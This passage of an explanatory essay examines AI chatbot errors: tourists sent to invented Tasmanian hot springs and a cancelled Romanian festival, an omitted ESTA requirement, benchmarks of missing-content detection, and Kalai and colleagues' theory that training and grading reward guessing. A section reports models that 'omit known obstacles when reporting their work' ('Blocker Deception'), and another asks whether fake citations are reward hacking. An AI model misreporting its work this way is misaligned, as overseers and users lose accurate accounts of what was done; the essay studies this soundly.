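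The hotel's owner, Kristy Probert, first got calls about the springs in September. Ralphs (2026) reported for CNN, in *AI on Australian travel company website sends tourists to nonexistent hot springs*, that the calls rose to about five a day and that at least two or three people were turning up at the hotel. The local river is so cold that people wear wetsuits to search it for sapphires and tin.

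The error came out because Probert did "a bit of research" and found the tour company's website, as she told the Australian broadcaster ABC in an interview that We Are Explorers quotes. ABC ran the story in January 2026. Scott Hennessy, whose company operates Tasmania Tours, told ABC that "our AI has messed up completely". He had outsourced the marketing to another firm and normally reviewed each post before it went up, but this one had appeared while he was abroad.

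The visitors lost time and money on a trip to a remote town. Travel Tomorrow describes them as increasingly angry, although Probert thought the mistake "quite a funny one". The company deleted the article and told CNN that the online hate and damage to its reputation had been "absolutely soul-destroying".

Until then, the springs had a page on a real tour operator's website. A chatbot that searched for hot springs in Tasmania could have found the page, summarised it accurately and cited it. The answer would be false, but it would not be a hallucination under the groundedness definition. No report shows that this happened, and Probert traced her visitors to the website itself. Still, the usual sign that a place is invented is that a search for it finds nothing, and that sign disappears once a page about the place is published.

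News reports can also contain errors. A photo caption in Ralphs's article gives the Weldborough Hotel's age as 250 years, but the British founded their first settlement in Tasmania in 1803. Ralphs names the cold river as the Weld, while Travel Tomorrow calls it the North George. At least one of these details is wrong, and a chatbot could repeat any of them accurately and with a citation.

### The festival at Jurilovca

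On the first weekend of September 2026, more than ten coaches and many private cars brought tourists to Jurilovca, a Romanian commune near the Danube Delta. Adevărul's *Peste 10 autocare cu turiști au ajuns la Jurilovca pentru un festival* (2026) reported that they had come for a festival of Lipovan borscht, a fish soup, but that there was no festival that year.

The event had once been real. It began in 2009 with about 200 people, and by 2023 the cooks were making 50,000 portions in 55 cauldrons, according to Népszava's *Bekamuzott a ChatGPT egy halászléfesztivált Dobrudzsában, tömegek utaztak oda hiába* (2026). Jurilovca suspended it in 2025 to save money, and the news agency Agerpres (2026) reported this in June, more than two months before the coaches came.

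After several tourists told the mayor, Eugen Ion, that ChatGPT had confirmed the festival, he asked ChatGPT himself. *Sute de oameni au ajuns în Jurilovca pentru un festival* (Tescan, 2026) quotes him as saying that the answer placed the festival on that weekend. Others from the local administration also tried it and got the same false information, according to Antena 3 CNN's *Sute de turiști s-au dus în weekend la un festival* (2026).

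ChatGPT does not seem to have started the rumour, though. It confirmed the error for people who checked. Ion said that travel agencies had been advertising the festival since early summer, with dates ranging from late August to mid-September, and that none of them had asked the council, which had always organised it. When the council tried to stop the trips, Népszava reports, some agencies refused to believe it and cited the internet and AI as proof that the festival was on. Antena 3 CNN also traces the false news to social media first and to ChatGPT second.

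The tourists needed a date, and it was never true that the festival would take place on 5 and 6 September 2026. The answer was therefore not just an outdated fact, even though the festival did take place every September for years. The 2024 festival fell on 21 and 22 September, but Eventya's *Lipovenesc Borscht Festival from Jurilovca* (2025), a listing for the edition that Jurilovca then suspended, gives the first weekend of September, as did some of the agencies' advertisements in 2026. ChatGPT may therefore have drawn on a recent but false web page, as in the table's bottom-left cell. The exact wording of the mayor's question is not known, so ChatGPT may instead have agreed with a question that already mentioned the weekend.

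Reports conflict on whether a correct page existed for ChatGPT to find. Adevărul reports that the council had announced there would be no festival. The mayor said the council had not announced a festival, so there wasn't one. If he was right, a search would have found several advertisements and no official denial, and the best answer would have been that the organisers had not confirmed any date.

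The tourists mostly lost a weekend and the cost of the journey. Romanian headlines put the number of tourists in the hundreds, which fits about ten coaches and many cars. The OECD's *AI-Generated Misinformation Leads Tourists to Nonexistent Festival in Romania*, another record labelled "AI generated", gives the number as "thousands".

### Hallucination, confabulation or bullshit

In ordinary use, a person who hallucinates sees or hears something that is not there. A chatbot that names a canyon from memory has not misperceived anything, and Kalai and colleagues concede that the error "differs fundamentally from the human perceptual experience". Some researchers prefer "confabulation", the clinical term for patients with memory disorders filling the gaps with false memories, without intending to deceive. That term better fits the Humantay canyon, whose name combines two real ones.

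The philosophers Michael Townsen Hicks, James Humphries and Joe Slater reject both words. In *ChatGPT is Bullshit* (2024), they borrow a definition from Harry Frankfurt, whose essay *On Bullshit* first appeared in 1986. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. To bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense, is to speak without caring whether what one says is true. Liars do care, because they have to keep track of the truth in order to hide it.
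2. Developers build language models to produce text that resembles human writing, not to convey accurate information about the world.
3. A model therefore produces all its statements, true and false alike, with no concern for the truth.
4. So its output is bullshit, at least in a "soft" sense that requires no intention to mislead.

They also define a "hard" sense, in which the speaker tries to deceive the audience about his or her aims. They are more tentative about whether this applies to ChatGPT, which depends on whether a program can have intentions.

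Both of the other words suggest that a system that normally perceives or remembers the world has briefly gone wrong. Hicks, Humphries and Slater think this misleads the public and policymakers, because a model that prints a false closing time has not malfunctioned. Rayid Ghani, a professor of machine learning at Carnegie Mellon University, made a similar point when he told the BBC that a model giving travel advice "just knows words".

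One problem with the argument is that it also applies to correct answers. If ChatGPT had given the right time for the last ropeway, that would have been bullshit too. The word describes how a model produces its text, so someone checking an itinerary still needs another term for the statements that are wrong.

The main reply is to the second and third steps. Producing text one word at a time does not by itself show indifference to truth, since human speakers do the same, as Kalai and colleagues remark. They also list several post-training methods that have reduced falsehoods such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions, and they cite research which found that a model's internal activity carries some information about whether its answer is accurate. If so, "no concern for the truth" is too strong, because something in the model tracks the truth at least part of the time.

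Hicks, Humphries and Slater could answer that Frankfurt's bullshitter may know the facts but not let them affect what he says. Pointing to a signal inside the model answers their objection only to the extent that the signal changes what the model prints. Even if DeepSeek-V3 had a signal that it lacked information about Adam Kalai's birthday, it still guessed three times.

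## What an answer leaves out

Airport staff refused to let Mery Caldass, a Spanish influencer, and her partner, Alejandro Cid, board their flight to Puerto Rico. A video of her crying at the airport drew more than six million views on TikTok in August 2025. *Don’t trust ChatGPT* (The Olive Press, 2025) quotes her on whether they needed a visa: "I always do research, but I asked ChatGPT, and it said no."

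The "no" was correct, because Spanish citizens do not need a visa for Puerto Rico, a US territory. But they do need an ESTA, an authorisation that travellers apply for online before boarding, and the couple didn't have one. The Indian broadcaster NDTV points out that citizens of other countries in the US Visa Waiver Program also need an ESTA instead of a visa.

The only claim in this answer was true, so it contained no invented, misplaced or outdated fact. Its fault was an omission. It left out something that a competent person doing the task would have included because it changes what the reader does. A travel agent asked this by a Spanish customer would have mentioned the ESTA, and the couple would have applied for one.

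The story rests on Caldass's own account. In *ChatGPT travel tip strands Spanish couple at airport, TikTok video goes viral*, Ata writes only that ChatGPT "allegedly omitted" the detail. If the full reply mentioned the ESTA further down and Caldass stopped reading at "no", the answer was complete. The damage was also smaller than the video suggests. Caldass posted from a concert in Puerto Rico the next day, according to View from the Wing's *Travel Influencer Asked ChatGPT If She Needed A Visa*.

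A few months earlier, Mark Pollard, an Australian marketing strategist and author, had also asked ChatGPT about a visa, for a conference in Chile. ChatGPT again said no visa was needed, but this time that was false, and he missed the conference. The OECD's *ChatGPT visa error strands Australian author at airport* (2025), another of the organisation's AI-generated summaries, describes the case. It places him at a Chilean airport, which needs a better source, but the type of error is the same wherever officials stopped him.

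The two travellers got the same answer to the same kind of question, and both got stuck at an airport. One way to tell the errors apart is to ask what would correct each answer. Adding a sentence about the ESTA would have corrected the first, but Pollard's had to change from "no" to "yes". Adding "if you hold a Chilean passport" would have made his answer true, but he didn't hold one, and an addition only counts if it fits the person asking. Pollard also never learned that he needed a visa, but calling that an omission as well as a false claim would count the same error twice.

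### Brevity and taste

A short answer can include everything important. The ten-word answer "No visa, but apply for an ESTA before you fly" would have got the couple onto the plane, whereas a ten-page plan for Puerto Rico that didn't mention the ESTA would not have.

Omissions are harder to tell apart from matters of taste, because almost any addition to a travel plan could change what somebody does. A traveller who reads about a good fish restaurant, for example, may eat there instead of somewhere else. An omission therefore has to meet both parts of the definition: competent people would include the item, and it would make a difference to the reader. Competent guides would agree that a plan must mention a document the traveller needs to board, but not that it must mention the restaurant.

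Some cases remain borderline, such as the Mexico City bar that Bing described without mentioning that it was a gay bar. Whether an answer is complete also depends on the reader's circumstances. An American flying to Puerto Rico from New York needs neither a visa nor an ESTA, so "no" would fully answer a question about whether they need either. A chatbot that doesn't know the traveller's nationality can't give a complete answer, and a competent adviser would ask what it is.

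Including everything doesn't solve the problem. If a plan opens with forty warnings about passports, insurance, tap water and sunburn, a reader can easily miss the one about the ESTA.

### A figure without its label

In financial summaries, the missing item is often a single word or phrase. Gap's merchandise margin for the third quarter of fiscal 2022 fell by 480 basis points as reported and by 370 after adjustment. The sentence "merchandise margin fell by 370 basis points" would match a figure in the release, but a reader who took that figure for the reported result would underestimate the fall by 1.1 percentage points.

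Leaving out the time period can do more harm. In the same release, Gap warned that its net sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage in the fourth quarter. Without "in the fourth quarter", the warning sounds like a forecast for the whole year. Brereton read it that way even with the full release available.

The table applies the test of what would put the answer right to these cases.

| Statement | What would put it right | Type of error |
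|---|---|---|
| A Spaniard needs no visa for Puerto Rico | Add that an ESTA is necessary | Omission |
| Pollard needs no visa for Chile | Replace "no visa" with "a visa" | False claim |
| Gap's merchandise margin fell by 370 basis points | Add "after adjustment" | Omission |
| Gap's sales could fall by a mid-single-digit percentage | Add "in the fourth quarter" | Omission |
| Gap's adjusted gross margin was 37.4% | Remove "adjusted" | False claim |

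Some people would classify the unlabelled figures differently. An accountant could fairly argue that a margin with no label means the reported margin, which makes the 370 false. Someone who searched the release for "370" would mark it correct. Two people counting the errors in one summary can therefore reach different totals even if they agree on every fact in it.

### Why gaps go unnoticed

A reader can look up a closing time that appears in a plan, but will notice that the ESTA is missing only if they already know it exists, and a reader who knows that has less need of the answer. The people who rank responses during post-training have the same problem. A rater who has never heard of the ESTA may well prefer a reply about Puerto Rico that omits it, because that reply is shorter and more definite. A checklist of required items helps, but someone has to write it first.

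Search doesn't always supply the missing facts either. A query about visas returns pages about visas, so the model may never receive one about other entry requirements. A page describing a hiking trail may not mention that the trail is closed, since the notice is on another site. Sometimes no page contains the missing fact, as may have been the case with the Jurilovca festival.

Another possible cause is how language models process text. Nearly all of them are transformers, neural networks built around a mechanism called attention. As the model computes the next token, attention weights each earlier token in the context by its relevance, and tokens with high weights have more influence on the result. A sentence about the ESTA can receive a high weight if it is in the context, but if it is missing, there are no tokens to weight.

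### A test of what is missing

Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025), in *AbsenceBench*, tested whether models can find such gaps under easy conditions. They gave a model an original document and a copy from which they had removed about a tenth of the lines, and asked it to list exactly what was missing. The test has 4,302 of these pairs, of three kinds:

- poems, cut to between 100 and 1,000 lines
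- sequences of numbers, some in ascending or descending order and some shuffled
- proposed changes to software on the code-sharing site GitHub, with 10 to 200 changed lines each

The two versions together average about 5,000 tokens, a small fraction of what current models can take in. A simple program could compare them line by line and get every answer right.

The scoring has to penalise wrong answers as well as missed ones. Suppose ten lines are missing from a poem of 100 lines. A model that copies out the whole poem has listed all ten, so its recall (the share of missing lines that it found) is 100%. But only ten of the 100 lines it listed were really missing, so its precision is 10%. Fu and colleagues therefore used the F1 score, which combines the two:

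F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

For the copied poem, this gives 2 × 0.1 × 1 / 1.1, or about 18%.

The table shows the scores of five of the 14 models. The first two generated intermediate reasoning before they answered.

| Model | Average | Software changes | Numbers | Poems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 71.2% | 30.9% | 95.4% | 87.3% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 69.6% | 40.0% | 96.0% | 72.7% |
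| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | 36.2% | 57.5% | 54.3% |
| GPT-4o | 42.0% | 39.4% | 48.1% | 38.4% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 14.7% | 17.3% | 21.9% | 4.9% |

No model scored above 40% on the software changes. Mixtral, the weakest model, has a perfect score at a similar length on the "needle in a haystack" test, in which a model has to find an out-of-place statement in a long text. Intermediate reasoning raised Gemini's average by 7.6 points and Claude's by 2.7, and added about 8,000 tokens per answer. Fu and colleagues suspect that the models used many of those tokens to write the document out again.

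Three of the models also took a reversed version of the test, with lines from a Harry Potter dataset added to the poems instead of lines removed. All three scored about 99% at finding the additions. At finding missing lines in poems, Claude 3.7 Sonnet (without reasoning) scored 73.5%, Llama 4 Maverick 32.8% and GPT-4.1 mini 30.2%. The difference is very large, though the comparison is a little unfair, since a line about Harry Potter stands out in an old poem, while a deletion often leaves text that still reads smoothly.

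The researchers tested whether attention was responsible by putting a marker reading "missing line" wherever they had removed something. Claude's average rose from 66.9% to 83.3%, GPT-4.1 mini's from 35.5% to 52.1% and Llama's from 40.2% to 62.1%. A row of ten underscores helped Claude almost as much, but gave the other two models only about two-thirds of the improvement. The gains from both markers are consistent with the idea that the models struggle because a gap contains nothing to attend to.

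But the markers also showed the models where each gap was and how many there were. That would make the task easier for any reader, including a person, so the improvement is only modest evidence about attention in particular. GPT-4.1 mini still scored barely half with every gap marked, so it must have had some other difficulty as well. Fu and colleagues call the explanation an initial hypothesis and claim only that it covers "at least one aspect" of the problem.

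The models in the test date from mid-2025 or earlier. The best models of late 2026 are far more capable, so these scores are a poor guide to how a current chatbot would do. The researchers ran no repeat trials to measure random variation, and they tried only two wordings of the request. In a variant of the test, Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8% to 66.1% when the instructions came after the two texts instead of before them.

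Even a perfect score would be weak evidence that a model can spot omissions in travel plans, because the test supplies the complete original. When ChatGPT left the ESTA out of its answer to Caldass, it had no full list of entry requirements to compare that answer with. A financial summary is closer to the test, since the model often has the whole results release in its context. But a good summary leaves out most of the release on purpose, so the model has to judge which of several hundred omissions would mislead an investor. Fu and colleagues did not test that kind of judgement, and they warn that solving their benchmark would not be enough to show that a model handles omissions well.

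### Fewer false claims, more missing ones

A developer can reduce false claims by having a model include only those it rates as almost certain to be true, but the model then leaves out more true ones. Suppose a model could put 100 useful statements in a plan for a week's holiday. It gives 50 of them a 98% chance of being true, 30 an 80% chance and the other 20 a 50% chance. If these estimates are well calibrated, 49 + 24 + 10 = 83 of them are true.

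| What the model includes | Claims made | False claims | True statements left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 100 | 17 | 0 |
| Only what it is at least 80% sure of | 80 | 7 | 10 |
| Only what it is at least 98% sure of | 50 | 1 | 34 |

The first step towards caution removes ten false claims and ten true ones, and the second removes only six more false claims but another 24 true ones. A grader who checks only the claims in the plan would still see accuracy rise from 83% to 91% and then to 98%, and would rate the shortest plan best. Some tests of travel plans guard against this by also requiring the plan to include certain items.

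How cautious the model should be depends on what each kind of error costs. Let F be the cost of a false statement, M the cost of leaving out a true one, and p the probability that the statement is true. Including it has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and leaving it out has an expected cost of p × M. Including it is therefore better when

p > F / (F + M)

If the two errors are equally bad, the model should include anything more likely true than false. But how bad they are varies greatly within one holiday. Applying for an ESTA unnecessarily wastes a little time and money, while not having a required one can mean missing a flight. If the second error is 19 times as bad as the first, the model should mention the ESTA whenever the estimated chance that the traveller needs one is above 1 in 20, so even a 10% chance is enough.

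The last ropeway down Mount Misen is the opposite case. A wrong time can leave hikers stuck on the summit, but if the plan had given no time, Dana Yao and her husband might have checked the timetable. If a wrong time is 19 times as bad as a missing one, the threshold for including a time is 95% confidence. Using the same threshold for the whole plan would be wrong for at least one of these two cases.

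The model can also state its uncertainty. "Check whether you need an ESTA" is sound advice at almost any level of confidence, and if the model writes "I couldn't confirm the time of the last ropeway", the hikers know they still need to look it up. Both statements work for a human reader much as the "missing line" markers did for the models. They are useful only in moderation, since a traveller who had to check all 100 items in a plan would get little help from it.

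The trade-off between completeness and accuracy holds when the model's knowledge is fixed. If a search raises its confidence in the ropeway time from 80% to near certainty, the model can include the time with little risk of error, which makes the plan both more complete and more accurate.

### Obstacles missing from a report

Models sometimes leave out things that have just happened in their own context. On 17 November 2026, OpenAI published test results for two new models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) goes through the company's summary of the results. On most tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the two models did about as well as the earlier GPT-6 Astra, but they were more likely to "omit known obstacles when reporting their work".

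OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports the increase in two tests and gives a missing file as an example of such an obstacle. Extra instructions in Codex, the company's coding agent, substantially reduced the omissions. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) discusses the problem under the heading "Blocker Deception". "Deception" is a stronger word than "omission", which applies whether or not anything in the model resembles an intention to mislead.

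The same fault could easily occur in travel plans or financial summaries, although these tests covered neither. Suppose an investor asks for a summary of a company's last four quarters and supplies four files, one of which won't open. A summary of the other three might contain nothing false, but a competent analyst would still mention the fourth file so that the investor could resend it instead of relying on an incomplete summary.

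The attention hypothesis doesn't explain this case well. A failed attempt to open a file normally puts an error message into the context, so the model has text to attend to. The success of the extra instructions also suggests that the models can often report an obstacle when something in the context prompts them to.

*OpenAI Publishes Prompting Guidance For GPT-6.2 Astra* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's guidance describes the model as more concise by default and suggests that developers revisit any instructions to "be concise". A model that writes shorter reports might omit obstacles along with padding, but the omissions are described in a separate document, and neither document establishes that brevity caused them. Even a very short report has room for a four-word sentence such as "One file was missing".

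## Why training rewards a plausible guess

In November 2025, three chatbots were asked "What does PGGB stand for?" ChatGPT suggested "Polynomial Gaussian Gradient Bandwidth", Claude named a fund on the New York Stock Exchange, and DeepSeek answered "Perfect Guard Group Buy". All three were wrong, and none abstained or asked for more context. The example comes from *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, the version of Kalai, Nachum and colleagues' 2025 paper that Nature published in April 2026.

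"Why Language Models Hallucinate" covers both stages of training. It proves, under simplified assumptions, that a pretrained model will make some errors even if the text it learns from contains none. It also argues that post-training produces models that guess, because developers aim for high scores on the usual tests and those tests reward guessing. This second argument is closer to real chatbots but harder to confirm.

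### Writing compared with judging

The proof compares writing a text with judging whether a text is valid, which Kalai and colleagues call the Is-It-Valid (IIV) problem. A language model can do both. It gives every text a probability, so it can act as a judge that accepts texts above a certain probability and rejects the rest. If this judge makes many mistakes, the model must also write many errors:

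err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

- err is the probability that the model writes an error.
- err_iiv is the share of test texts that the judge gets wrong. Half of the test texts are valid and appear as often as they would in the training data. The other half are random picks from all plausible errors. The judge accepts a text if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|.
- |V| is the number of valid texts, and |E| is the number of plausible errors.
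- δ (delta) concerns the texts that the judge accepts. It is the difference between the total probability the model gives them and their actual share of the language that the training data come from.

The judge can wrongly accept an error or reject a valid text. Each error it accepts makes up only 1/(2|E|) of the test, but the model writes that error with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as much.

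The second case is the valid texts that the judge rejects. Their share of real language is twice their share of the test, because valid texts make up only half of the test. The model assigns about that much probability, to within δ, to all the texts the judge rejects. Very little of it can go to valid texts, since there are only |V| of them and each gets at most 1/|E|, so the rest goes to errors. Adding the two cases gives the bound.

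Suppose a model knows nothing about the closing times of 1,000 small museums, and each museum could close at any of the 48 half-hours in a day. There are 1,000 true statements and 47,000 false ones. A model that spreads its probability evenly gives each statement 1/48,000. That is just below the threshold of 1/47,000, so the judge rejects everything and is wrong about every valid text, which is half of the test. No statement is above the threshold, so δ is zero. The bound is then

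2 × 0.5 − 1,000/47,000 = 0.979

The model's actual error rate is also 0.979 (47/48). In this example, the factor of 2 arises because a guesser with no information is wrong almost every time when writing an answer, but only half the time when judging one.

Spelling, by contrast, follows patterns, so a judge can easily learn to reject "Greatings. How kan eye help?", one of the paper's sample errors. This puts err_iiv near zero, so the bound allows a model to spell perfectly, and current models nearly do.

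### Why a base model is calibrated

A model that answered every question with "I don't know" would never state a falsehood. The bound allows this because the model gives nearly all its probability to a phrase that is rare in real text, which makes its δ close to 1. The bound therefore matters only for models with a small δ.

Kalai and colleagues treat δ as a measure of calibration. A base model is calibrated in this sense if it produces each kind of text about as often as people do. A small δ is a weak condition because it requires this match at only one threshold, and even a model that gave every text the same probability would meet it.

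Pretraining pushes δ towards zero. It minimises a quantity called cross-entropy loss, the average of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a training text x. Suppose that a group of texts makes up 20% of the data but the model gives the group 30%. The part of the loss that depends on this split is

−0.2 × ln(0.3) − 0.8 × ln(0.7) = 0.526

If the model lowers the group's probability to 20%, the loss falls to 0.500. Training tends to remove this kind of mismatch because correcting it lowers the loss. In OpenAI's published charts for GPT-4, the base model's confidence on multiple-choice questions closely matched how often it was right, but the match was worse after reinforcement learning.

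Good calibration does not make a model truthful. A model could give only wrong answers, state 0% confidence in each and be perfectly calibrated. For this reason, Kalai and colleagues object to using the calibration score of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, as a measure of hallucination.

### Facts seen only once

Some facts, such as birthdays, follow no pattern, so knowing a thousand people's birthdays doesn't help a model guess the next person's. For these facts, the lower bound on a base model's error rate is roughly the share of them that appear exactly once in the training data.

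The explanation uses Alan Turing's method for estimating the "missing mass", the chance that the next item in a sample will be one that has not appeared before. The estimate is the number of items seen exactly once divided by the sample size. Suppose the training data contain ten statements about closing times: four about the Louvre, four about the Prado and one each about two small-town museums. The chance that the next statement concerns a new museum is then about 2/10.

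This method works because the next statement is similar to one picked at random from the ten. If we remove one of the ten at random, there is a two in ten chance that its museum doesn't appear in the other nine. The next statement has about the same chance of naming a museum that hasn't appeared before.

In this argument, the errors therefore come mostly from facts the model has never seen, and the facts seen once only indicate how common the unseen ones are. A calibrated model can't avoid these errors by abstaining, because it writes "I don't know" no more often than the training text does, and text about a museum's hours usually gives a time.

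The full bound, Theorem 2 in the 2025 paper and Theorem 3 in the Nature version, is

err ≥ sr − 2/min|E_c| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here sr is the singleton rate, which is the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data divided by the number of training examples, N. E_c is the set of wrong answers to a question c, and min|E_c| is the size of the smallest such set. The bound holds with at least 99% probability.

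Take 100 million training examples about closing times, in which 20 million places appear only once, so sr is 0.2. With 48 half-hour slots, each place has 47 wrong answers. If δ is zero, the bound is

0.2 − 2/47 − (35 + 6 × 18.42)/10,000 = 0.2 − 0.043 − 0.015 = 0.14

A base model would thus get at least about 14% of closing times wrong. For birthdays, with 364 wrong answers each, the same inputs give 18%. The theorem also includes an upper limit: some calibrated model can keep its error rate below

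sr − sr/(max|E_c| + 1) + 13/√N

For the closing times, this is 19.7%. The best possible calibrated model would therefore make errors between 14% and 20% of the time.

The lower limit needs a lot of data to be useful. With one million examples instead of 100 million, it drops to 4%, and with 10,000 it is below zero. It also gives no minimum for widely repeated facts. Country capitals appear many times in any large collection of text, so their singleton rate is zero, and models rarely get them wrong.

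### Closing times are not random

The theorem assumes that each correct answer is an independent random pick from the possible answers. This is reasonable for birthdays but not for closing times. Few museums close at 3:30 a.m., and branches of one restaurant chain often keep the same hours.

Suppose instead that 50% of museums close at 5 p.m., 30% at 6 p.m., 15% at 4 p.m. and 5% at 8 p.m. A calibrated model that has never seen a particular museum would guess in these proportions and be right with a probability of

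0.5² + 0.3² + 0.15² + 0.05² = 0.365

When guessing the closing time of a place it has never seen, the model would be wrong 63.5% of the time, compared with 98% for a random pick from 48 time slots. If a fifth of the questions concern such places and it makes no other errors, it is wrong 12.7% of the time overall. That is below the theorem's 14% minimum, so that minimum does not apply to real closing times.

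The bound is still uninformative if the options are restricted to the four plausible times. Each museum then has three wrong answers, and subtracting 2/3 from a singleton rate of 0.2 gives a negative number. The general point still holds, because the model can't determine museum hours that weren't in its training data. But because closing times cluster around a few values, its guesses are right more often and its wrong guesses are more believable, since a traveller would question a closing time of 3:30 a.m. but not one of 5 p.m.

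Other assumptions make the bound too low. Real training data contain old and mistaken pages, and users' questions differ from the text the model learned from. Kalai and colleagues expect both to raise the error rate. The 14% is best read as an illustration of the mechanism, because nobody has measured the singleton rate for closing times on the web.

### Errors that rarity does not explain

*Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (Kalai and Vempala, 2024) presents an earlier version of the theorem that does not account for users' questions or abstentions. According to the paper, the argument does not cover mistakes about facts that appear many times in the training data, or about arithmetic, which follows rules, because there is no statistical reason for a model to make them.

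Rarity in the training data doesn't easily explain invented references to books and articles. Most publications appear in several places, such as journal sites, authors' web pages and other papers' reference lists, so few should appear only once in the training data. Yet fake references are among the best-known hallucinations. Kalai and colleagues suggest that the cause is the model itself, since a neural network stores titles less reliably than a database does.

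Counting the Ds in "DEEPSEEK" is another task that suits the model poorly, because it receives the word as tokens, such as D/EEP/SEE/K, rather than as letters. Kalai and colleagues report that DeepSeek-V3 repeatedly got the count wrong, but DeepSeek-R1, which writes out its reasoning first, spelled the word letter by letter and correctly found one D.

The theorem also does little to explain Bing's summary of Gap's results. Gap published the results after the model's training data appears to have ended, so their absence from the data had nothing to do with how rarely people repeated them. Kalai and Vempala see no clear statistical argument that a model must make errors when it has the source text, such as putting the wrong label on Gap's gross margin. In principle, a system could check its answer against the text and remove the mistake.

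### An experiment with film facts

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between singletons and errors on models small enough to control completely. They took facts from the film database IMDb, each listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and trained bigram models on 10,000 of them at a time. A bigram model predicts each item from the one before it, so it can easily join the start of one true fact to the end of another.

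The researchers varied how often facts repeated, which moved the share of singletons (facts that appear only once in the training data) from 0% to 100%. The rate of false statements rose roughly in a straight line, from about 0% to about 50%. This supports the prediction that the rate rises with the share of singletons. The slope of about one half does not contradict the bound, because the bound subtracts miscalibration, which also grew as singletons became more common.

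They also deliberately miscalibrated the models by repeating as little as 5% of the training data, which concentrated the models' probability on facts they had learned well. This cut hallucination by up to 40%, and the improvement was statistically significant in six of the eight set-ups, which included larger models trained on short biographies. Developers usually do the opposite and remove duplicates from training data, which creates more singletons.

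But accuracy stayed about the same. A traveller who asked about one small museum would gain little from a model that had only become more likely to write about famous ones. The journal version lists its reviewers as "A.K., OpenAI" and "S.S.V., Georgia Institute of Technology", evidently Kalai and Vempala. They know the theorem very well, but they also had an interest in seeing it confirmed.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

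Despite their paper's title, Kalai and Vempala warn against reading it as showing "that hallucination is inevitable". Their bound applies to calibrated models, and post-training can make a model less calibrated and more reliable. Kalai and colleagues describe a simple system that never hallucinates. It answers fixed questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, from a database, does calculations with a calculator, and replies "I don't know" to everything else.

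Others disagree. Kalai and colleagues cite Lauren Leffer's 2024 *Scientific American* article, "AI Chatbots Will Never Stop Hallucinating". They also describe theoretical work by Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) and by Kalavasis and colleagues (2025) showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that goes beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid output or fail to produce the full range of valid output.

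Most of this disagreement is about what people expect a model to do. The database with a calculator avoids errors but is useless for planning a trip. The work on range and validity shows more generally that a model that avoids all errors has to give something up. Some questions, such as the date of an unlisted birthday, have no available answer, so Kalai and colleagues conclude that accuracy will never reach 100%, though a model can still decline to answer them. These results don't set a minimum error rate for an assistant that is free to abstain, but they also don't show how to build one that is both error-free and as useful as people want.

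Web search can put a small museum's own page into the model's context. A model can learn to copy an opening time from a page, so the singleton rate no longer limits its accuracy on such facts. The hard cases are then facts that no page states, such as a closure that began this morning. When a search finds nothing, the model again has to guess or abstain, and which it does depends on what post-training rewarded.

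### Tests that reward guessing

Most tests of language models give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". If a model's guess has a probability p of being right, guessing earns p points on average and abstaining earns zero. Guessing scores better whenever p is above zero, even if the model is guessing someone's birthday with a 1 in 365 chance of being right.

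Kalai and colleagues show the effect with two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. The scores in the fourth row are derived from the first two rows.

| | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |
| Score if a wrong answer costs one point | −4.8 | −56.2 |
| Right when told to make a best guess | 21.8% | 20.2% |

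o4-mini looks better than GPT-5-mini on accuracy alone, but it gave more than three times as many wrong answers. When both models were told to guess, GPT-5-mini scored slightly higher. It had scored lower in the normal test because it abstained from some questions, not because it lacked knowledge.

The researchers also reviewed ten influential benchmarks, including tests of mathematics, programming and expert knowledge. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, which uses real requests from users and a ten-point scale. Even there, saying "I don't know" could score 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair answer with some hallucinations could score 5 or 6.

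People who rate answers during post-training may add to the problem. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) points out that raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones, and that a reward model trained on their choices learns to score answers the same way.

The weakest step in the argument is from benchmarks to models. Developers choose data and methods partly by looking at benchmark scores, so right-or-wrong grading plausibly influences how much their models guess. But they also run their own tests for hallucination, and outsiders can't see how much weight they give each test. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name both missing knowledge and bad incentives as causes but do not separate the two by experiment. It proposes separating them by comparing obscure but real cases with unanswerable ones, because a model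 should know about equally little in both but the honest answer differs.

### A penalty for wrong answers

The standard remedy is to subtract points for wrong answers. Suppose that a right answer earns 1 point, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −L. The rule for including a doubtful statement in a travel plan applies here too, with a cost of L for a false statement and 1 for leaving out a true one. Answering therefore pays off when the probability of being right, p, satisfies

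p > L / (1 + L)

Call this threshold t. Solving for L gives the penalty that makes answering worthwhile only above a confidence of t:

L = t / (1 − t)

| Confidence threshold (t) | Penalty for a wrong answer (L) |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0 |
| 50% | 1 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 90% | 9 |

The 2025 paper misprints the penalty for a 75% threshold as 2. The correct value is 3, which the Nature version uses. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of 67%. A test can also reward abstention instead of penalizing errors. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer 0 and an abstention 0.75, the model should again answer only when it is more than 75% sure.

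The American SAT once used penalties like these, and so have several Indian entrance exams. Kalai and colleagues' new proposal is to state the penalty in each question, as exams for people do in their instructions. They originally called the stated thresholds "confidence targets". In the Nature version, they call a test that states its scoring an "open rubric".

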